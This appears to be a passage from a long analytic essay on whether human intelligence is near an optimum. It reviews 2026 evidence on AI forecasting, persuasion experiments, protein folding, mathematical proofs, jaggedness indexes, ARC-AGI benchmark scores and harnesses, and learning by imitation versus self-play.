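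The bots may also have reached this level without better judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's and that its advantage is speed. A model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. On this account, people use judgement as a shortcut when careful analysis would take too long.

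Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. That is premature for forecasting, because AI has matched trained teams but has not clearly beaten them.

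### Persuasion

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

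The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations during their career.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
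|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. This counts against the prediction that practice should let people close most of the gap with a machine.

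The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones.

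This tie is the best evidence from these contests that human intelligence is near an optimum, because it separates the quality of the argument from speed and volume. But there may be little anybody can do to persuade a stranger in 50-word messages, in which case we can't infer from the tie how good human minds are. A stronger model might also pull ahead under the same restrictions.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

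Neither experiment tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". In their essay, they had already dismissed a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus for charity, arguing that people often donate voluntarily. These experiments asked for even less, since changing one's mind about a policy costs nothing and the other experiment involved only £1. A better test might be to persuade people to hand over their savings, but no ethics board would allow that with real money.

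Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later. The results apply only to typed conversations between strangers. The participants could not paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, which probably slowed them further.

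### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and for fifty years biologists tried to work out the shape from the sequence. Every two years, research groups compete to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. At the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

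People can help to work out protein structures. In 2011 players of the online game Foldit produced a model of a viral enzyme within three weeks that helped scientists determine its structure, which the scientists had failed to do for more than a decade. The players relied on software that calculated how stable each shape was. No person can look at a new protein sequence and write down the positions of thousands of atoms, so human performance without a computer is close to zero, and AI has a great deal of room to exceed it.

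For single proteins with a stable shape, AlphaFold's predictions were almost as accurate as the contest could measure, and it made them without a general theory that biologists could learn and apply. In Asia Times, Smith suggests that nature may contain many "cloud laws", patterns too complex for people to state but regular enough for AI to use. Protein folding fits this description well. If many other problems do too, the human habit of looking for short explanations will often be far from the best method, though it works well when data are scarce.

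### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a way to test whether AI can exceed the best people, with no luck involved. To show this, a machine has to solve problems that people could not, so even hard exams are of limited use. Mathematicians wrote most of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI, and knew the answers. A perfect score on those questions would show only that a machine had caught up with the people who wrote them.

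In 2026 AI apparently began to solve famous mathematical problems that people had not. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomial equations that had been open for 87 years, and that Terence Tao used AI to help understand the solution. He adds that many of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are now almost easy for the best models.

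The blogger thezvi reported an even bigger result that November in *AI #196*. He wrote that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If a proof passes Lean's check, the main remaining risk is that someone translated the original statement wrongly, which experts can check by reading a small part of the code. Both this report and the previous one are second-hand, and this one concerns a person and a machine working together.

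If the results hold, AI has gone well past what mathematicians had achieved by themselves. It is harder to tell whether it had better ideas. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, and it can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a fast searcher has a great advantage. Working faster and running many copies can also produce long proofs. If people had put 1,000 years of full-time work into a problem, 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do as much work in under four days. They could succeed where people had failed without having any idea that was beyond a good mathematician.

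The shortened proof is some evidence about this. Cutting 99.6% of the lines suggests that most of the first version was repetition or detours, which a fast system can get through easily. But lines of code are a poor measure of ideas, because Lean needs many small steps that a mathematician would leave out. A better test would be whether mathematicians who study the proof can use its methods on other problems. If they can, the ideas were within human reach, although nobody had found them in 167 years.

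### Large, small and unknown headroom

There is a lot of room to do better than the best people in chess, Go and protein structure, and in mathematics too if the reported proofs hold. There was little room in checkers. There may also be little in short written arguments, but the only evidence for that is a single tie. Nobody can yet tell how much room there is in forecasting.

The fields with large headroom all let a machine try an answer, find out quickly whether it is right, and try again millions of times. Forecasters cannot do this, because an election gives one result every few years. So if AI does level off near the best human forecasters, the reason may be that the world is unpredictable, which would be a permanent limit, or that people and machines both get too little feedback to learn from, which would not be permanent.

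## How uneven current AI systems are

To tell whether one AI system is uneven, researchers first need to put its scores in different fields on the same scale. For example, a lead of 700 Elo points in chess and a lead of 5.6 points in persuasion have no common unit.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use the differences between people as that scale. The group works at Google DeepMind. A model's score x on a task becomes

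z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is people's average score on the task and σ is their standard deviation. Morris and colleagues then clip each z at a limit such as +3 or −3, so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

J = √(Σ (z − z̄)² / N),

where z̄ is the average of the N z-scores. A system that beats people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally bad at everything.

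The example uses two tests, the AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, who get 6.24 questions right on average (standard deviation 3.5). ARC-AGI-1 is the first version of Chollet's visual puzzles, on which people average 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8).

| Model | AIME | ARC-AGI-1 | Average z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = +1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
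| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = +2.29) | 75% (z = +0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved most where its predecessor was weak, so its profile is smoother.

Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues leave the measurement of real models to later work. If Gemini 3 Pro scored −3 on a third task, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19, while a score of +1.38, its current average, would lower the index to 0.74. The comparison groups also differ between the two tasks. AIME entrants have already done well in an earlier contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from ordinary adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the +3 limit in mathematics, which would raise their indexes to 2.01 and 1.26.

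### How a profile can look too smooth

Clipping cuts off the spikes that interest people who expect AI to far surpass humans in some abilities. If a system scores ten standard deviations above the human average on one task and at the average on another, its index is 5 without clipping, but clipping scores at 3 reduces it to 1.5.

Easy tests have the same effect. The AIME has only 15 questions, so no model can have a z above 2.50 on it, even one that can prove theorems no mathematician could. On ARC-AGI-1, a perfect score gives a z of only 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore have an index of 0.47, whatever its real strengths and weaknesses. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. With a perfect AIME score, its index would be 0.52. That is far lower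 than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50, but part of the drop would come from the tests' maximum scores.

The index also doesn't show whether a system is worse than people at anything. A model with z-scores of +3 and 0 has an index of 1.5, and so does one with +1.5 and −1.5, but only the second falls below the human level. The near-optimality hypothesis is about how far a system exceeds people in its strongest abilities, so testing it requires the system's score on each ability.

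Individual people are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with a group average. If skill at mathematics and skill at visual puzzles have a correlation of 0.4, the gap between one person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Roughly one person in 170 would then have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on these two tests, and one in ten would have a gap as wide as that of the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro.

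### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested more abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They scored AI systems out of 10 on each of ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. A system gets full marks if it matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
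|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but three abilities did not improve. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 is slightly more uneven by this measure. The two-task example, however, suggests that models are becoming less uneven. The result can therefore depend on which abilities researchers choose to measure.

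The worst result is for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it later. The tests include recalling a story or a film, remembering when and where something happened, and continuing to follow a user's corrections over time. The low score for speed is more surprising, because the system writes much faster than any person, but the speed tests also include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer.

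This profile can show where AI falls short of people, so it is a reasonable test of whether AI has caught up with them. It can't show how far AI exceeds them, because a model that solves a famous open problem gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that has mastered ordinary calculus.

The total also depends on arbitrary choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that although psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, researchers still choose the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used the geometric mean, another standard average that multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would have been zero because of a zero in memory.

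Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) has a different list. Its ten faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes testing each system on new, unpublished tasks for every faculty, and giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score is the percentage of those people it beats.

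So far the profiles in that framework are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are too few or too public to fill them in, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A completed profile would again fail to show how far AI is from the best possible performance, because it would record the percentage of people AI outperforms, which can't exceed 100.

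### Abilities that few tests cover

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that gaps in testing hide AI's greatest weaknesses, which they list as metacognition, switching strategies, learning throughout life, thinking of new explanations, social reasoning and common sense, and emotional intelligence. They looked at 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when releasing leading models in late 2025. Nearly all of them measured abilities in which AI had already made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires a solver to adapt to new rules, and a test of customer service. An AI model classified the benchmarks, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

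Mineault and colleagues also asked three leading models, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote good code for a board with movable pieces, but none could do the whole task reliably. The most common failure was a position that broke the rules of chess, such as one where Black was already in check with White to play. In separate sessions, Anthropic's coding agent repeated the same approach after feedback, even though the program it was writing already included chess software that could have checked each position.

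This is a good example of an unexpected valley, since checking one's work seems easier than programming the board. But it is a single task, tested on models from late 2025, and Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix the problem. They put more weight on a pattern in long tasks. The length of task that models can finish 50% of the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, but the length they can finish 80% of the time has stayed at about a fifth of the 50% length.

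Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theoretical reason why unevenness might outlast progress. He compares a model's knowledge to the pillars of a bridge, with weak planks between them. Suppose short spans of 2 metres alternate with long ones of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages

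0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Doubling the number of pillars shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Similarly, a model trained on more data may make fewer mistakes everywhere, but those mistakes may be as unevenly spread as before. Gans assumes that new knowledge arrives in the same irregular pattern as the old. If developers instead add knowledge where the gaps are widest, the unevenness need not persist.

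### One general factor

Other research seems to contradict this unevenness. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single general factor. AI models follow a similar pattern.

| Source | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | One factor accounts for 75% of the variation on ten benchmarks |
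| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 | One factor accounts for 90% of the variation on five benchmarks |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024) attributed 65.6% of the variance in benchmark scores to a general factor. Knowing how good a model is overall therefore helps a lot in predicting its score on most benchmarks.

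These findings are evidence against a strong form of unevenness, in which models specialise and progress at mathematics is unrelated to progress at writing. They are compatible with jaggedness relative to people. Suppose three models have z-scores of +1, +2 and +3 in mathematics and −2, −1 and 0 in visual puzzles. A single factor explains every difference between the models, because each is better than the last at both tasks. But all three are three standard deviations better at mathematics than at puzzles, and each has a jaggedness index of 1.5.

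Comparing a wide range of models also makes the general factor look stronger. In a group of children aged 4 to 14, the best readers would tend to be the fastest runners, because older children do better at both. Newer and larger AI models are likewise better at almost everything. Among models of the same age and size, the general factor might explain much less of the variation in scores.

The choice of tests matters too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its result partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. If developers mostly report tests of the abilities they have trained, a general factor among those tests is weak evidence about the abilities that Mineault and colleagues think are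 missing.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's own ARC-AGI benchmarks are the closest to his idea of intelligence. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule and only a few examples, so Chollet hoped that memorised answers would be useless. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but often requires several rules in sequence. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

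*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, reports the results of earlier competitions. The winner of the first, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%. The following year's winner scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a competition entry that ran offline reached 91.25% in December 2026.

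High scores do not prove that these systems learn efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains that a developer could make up for the lack of examples by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the grids contained only numbers and the instructions never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

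Under Chollet's 2019 formula, such practice lowers a system's intelligence even as it raises its score on the puzzles. The system starts with more of the solution, which raises its priors (P), and has less left to work out, which lowers the generalisation difficulty (GD). The puzzle score is not adjusted for either change.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the plan as a way to make the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

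The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and used only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that the typical person finished every one.

For each level, the baseline h is the number of actions taken by a slightly better than typical player among those who completed it. If four or five people did, for example, it is the third best. An AI that needs a actions scores

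(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needed 100, it would score 1%. The foundation normally stops a run when the AI has used five times as many actions as the person, at which point finishing the level would earn only 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how long an AI may think between them.

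A game's total is a weighted average in which later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 and the last 5/15. The total cannot exceed 100%, and an AI that misses the last level can get at most 10/15, or 67%.

These rules reward better-than-human efficiency only slightly. If the human baseline is 20 actions, an AI that needs 19 scores 111%, and one that needs 18 scores 115%, the same as one that needs 2. The extra points can offset lower scores on other levels but cannot lift the total above 100%. Suppose an AI scores 115% on the first four levels and needs 10% more actions than the baseline on the fifth, for a score of 83%. Its weighted average is 104%, which the rules cut to 100%. The scoring was stricter at launch. The baseline was then the second-best player out of ten, and beating it earned nothing extra, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers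 $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

A perfect score therefore roughly means that an AI learns these games in as few moves as a good ordinary player. It cannot show whether the AI is slightly better than people or ten times better. *VISTA* (2026) reports the total number of actions separately for this reason.

### From 0.5% to 100%

In the April revision of the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI would get that last score if it finished every level and took about 26% more actions than the human baseline on each one.

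On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses older parts of the conversation when they become too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
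|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped Astra a great deal when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it kept its earlier thoughts. This suggests that forgetting, rather than poor reasoning, caused most of its losses on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found the same problem with the previous model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and condensing old material. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, against 7.8% officially. That is nearly five times as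 high, not three times as OpenAI's title says, so the two scores may not come from the same games.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% score to the harness. That is a good reason not to compare it with other models' standard scores. But the Provider Adapter is the fairer condition for comparing the model with people, because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human players could.

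Some harnesses give a misleading advantage. The foundation reports that a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had designed it with a few of the public games in mind, so it supplied some of the intelligence that the test was meant to measure. Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admits that they make companies harder to compare, but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

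In the most recent result, from December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal. The winner of a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. People build competition entries specifically for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of general learning ability.

### Is this sample efficiency?

ARC Prize says that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, evidently using the Provider Adapter. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can learn something unfamiliar from as little experience as a person, but there are several reasons not to conclude more from it.

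Only the moves count as experience, not what the model learned before the first one. People also come to the games with years of experience, some of it with other video games, though Astra has trained on far more text than anyone could read. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, while ARC Prize credits better reasoning, and both explanations could be right.

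The score also leaves out thinking time, as does Chollet's formula. Astra's run at high effort cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people can finish most of the games in a few minutes. People might also need fewer moves if they had unlimited patience to think, so part of Astra's efficiency may come from its speed.

Researchers also disagree about why earlier models did so badly. The foundation concludes from the Duke experiment that models could already read the screen well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception affects performance more than planning does. People see a picture, but a model may receive the same screen as 4,096 numbers. If perception is the main obstacle, the low scores in March were partly due to poor perception and are weaker evidence about how well models learn.

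### Closing, moving or hidden

AI systems are no longer especially weak at visual puzzles. On the scale that Morris and colleagues use, ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from −1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to +0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro and +1.46 for Claude Opus 5, which is almost as high as the test allows. The same happened on ARC-AGI-3 in nine months, at least for models that can keep their reasoning.

Tools now mostly hide AI systems' weakness in long-term memory. A provider adapter lets a model remember what it thought earlier in a game, but it does not turn 50 games of experience into a lasting skill, as practice does for a person. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, tools included, since people will use them that way. That is sensible for judging what a system can do, but a test of whether AI can learn as people do would have to run for weeks and check whether the system does better on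 the last day than a fresh copy with the same notes.

Valleys also seem to move because of how people look for them. The foundation designs each version of ARC to be easy for people and hard for AI, and starts on a new version as models catch up, so there will always be a recent test with a deep valley, even if valleys are becoming rarer. Testing can also make AI look more even than it is, because developers work on the weaknesses that well-known tests reveal. Competition winners' scores on ARC-AGI-2, one of the two exceptions in the survey by Mineault and colleagues, rose from 24% to over 90% in a year. Weaknesses in metacognition or social judgement may last longer simply because fewer tests expose them.

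Current AI is clearly uneven, but nothing in these profiles suggests that it stops improving near the human level. They could hardly show such a limit, because nearly all the tests only measure performance up to about that level. ARC-AGI-3 could measure beyond it using data that the foundation already collects. The foundation maps the possible positions in each game level as a network, so for the smaller levels it could calculate the fewest moves that a player who already knew the rules would need to win. Comparing that minimum with the number of moves taken by the best people and the best models would give a rough measure of how much room for improvement there is in learning an unfamiliar game.

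## Whether human data sets the ceiling on AI

If AI stopped improving near the human level, that would not prove that people are near an optimum. Current models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and a model that only imitates that text may never get much better than the people who wrote it. At least four explanations could account for a plateau near the human level, an uneven profile of abilities, or both.

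| Explanation | Where AI should slow down | What would get it moving again |
|---|---|---|
| People are near the optimum | Just above the best people, in anything that depends on quality of thought | Nothing |
| Models inherit the limits of human text | Near the level of the text, in systems that learn by imitation | Learning from experience instead |
| Training works only where a computer can check the answer | In fields without quick, reliable checks, but not in mathematics, programming or games | Better ways to check |
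| Current designs lack parts, such as lasting memory | On tasks that need the missing part, whatever the training data | A new design |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. But only the claim that human intelligence is near an optimum implies that no change to the data, the checks or the design would take AI far beyond the best human thinking. Researchers can therefore learn the most by removing one of the other limits and seeing whether AI keeps improving.

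### Why unevenness might last

Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives four reasons to think that AI may keep getting better and still be bad at important things. Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University.

- Checking: developers can train a model intensively when they have a reliable signal of success, such as whether a program runs. They have no such signal for business strategy, or even for planning a child's summer camps.
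- Context: a programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages university finances, which means knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to call when an online form doesn't work. Very little of that is written down in one place.
- Opponents: nobody is trying to make a scientist's AI assistant fail, but an army's enemies would try to make its AI fail.
- Physical work: Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment. She doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a colleague with decades in the laboratory.

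All of these reasons could hold even if people were far from an optimum. A shortage of checks limits what a model can learn, while opponents and missing context mostly limit where people can use what it has learned. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a mathematical version of the first reason, in which abilities that training barely rewards improve slowly, but it reports no experiments.

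Many people expect the unevenness to pass. Some think companies will soon be able to hire "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner's clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It puts GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A single line can't show the uneven abilities of the leading models of 2024, which got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to count how many times two lines crossed.

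Toner accepts that these people may be right, and that AI may eventually outperform humans at most or all things. She disagrees with them mainly about how much the order and timing of those advances matter. Since her talk, AI has gone from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which shows how quickly it can improve at something it did badly. But an automated researcher would still have to wait years to learn whether a ten-year business plan had worked.

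### Learning without human games

DeepMind removed human data from Go in 2017. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned to imitate moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play, and improved by repeating three steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search program follows the promising moves further ahead, and usually finds something better than the network's first suggestion.
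3. After the game, the network trains to suggest what the search found and to predict who won.

A better network then makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. This network predicted the experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. Later that year AlphaZero used the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

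Programs that never saw a human game went well past the human level at these games, which they should not have been able to do if people were near the optimum. The network that imitated people was the weaker player. But a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times that many in its first three days. Chollet could therefore accept that the programs play better and still believe that people are close to the limit in sample efficiency.

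Self-taught programs are also uneven, so human data are not the only cause. AlphaGo Zero took a long time to learn ladders, a simple pattern of capture that human beginners learn early. The Go program that lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur had learned mainly by playing against itself.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, is a better test of general learning. It practised on a huge number of computer-generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. On new tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. A machine can therefore become a fast learner without studying human examples, at least in a simple world. We can't tell from the experiment whether more training would have made it learn much faster than people.

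### Better than the teachers

Imitation can also produce a model that is better than the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), named for this effect, demonstrates it in chess. The researchers trained small models on text records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. Each model was trained only on players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the one trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players it imitated.

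The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely options. The usual method raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model makes each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that imitates the players perfectly at this temperature cannot outperform the best of them if they all contribute equally to every kind of position, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

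Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and 10% choose each of six bad ones. At T = 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time. At T = 0.5, it finds it

0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73%

of the time, and as T approaches zero it finds it almost always. In effect, the model lets its teachers vote and plays the most popular move.

Voting can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose five experts answer questions with ten options each. Each expert knows one of five subjects perfectly and guesses in the other four, so each gets 28% right. On any question, the right answer receives 28% of the votes and each wrong answer 8%. A model that always gives the most popular answer gets every question right. This may partly explain why a language model can know more subjects than any of the people who wrote its training text.

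But voting removes only mistakes that different people make in different ways. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model at a temperature near zero falls into it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues think a similar problem held back the model trained on players up to 1500, because those players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't account for the difference between 1500 and 2000 players. They could compare variety only in positions that occurred in many games, which excludes much of the middlegame.

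The voting helped most in a few positions. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues caution that the models only made fewer errors, which is not evidence that a machine can find solutions no human expert could.

These chess models levelled off at or a little above the level of their teachers, as the near-optimality hypothesis predicts for AI in general, but the best chess programs are about 2,000 points stronger. So if a system learned by imitation, a plateau just above the human level is weak evidence of an optimum. The DeepMind network that learned from a chess program's analysis played much better, but it was also larger, so its better teacher may not explain the whole difference.

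### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers of leading language models now follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and a program checks its answers. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common method. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method then calculates

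advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

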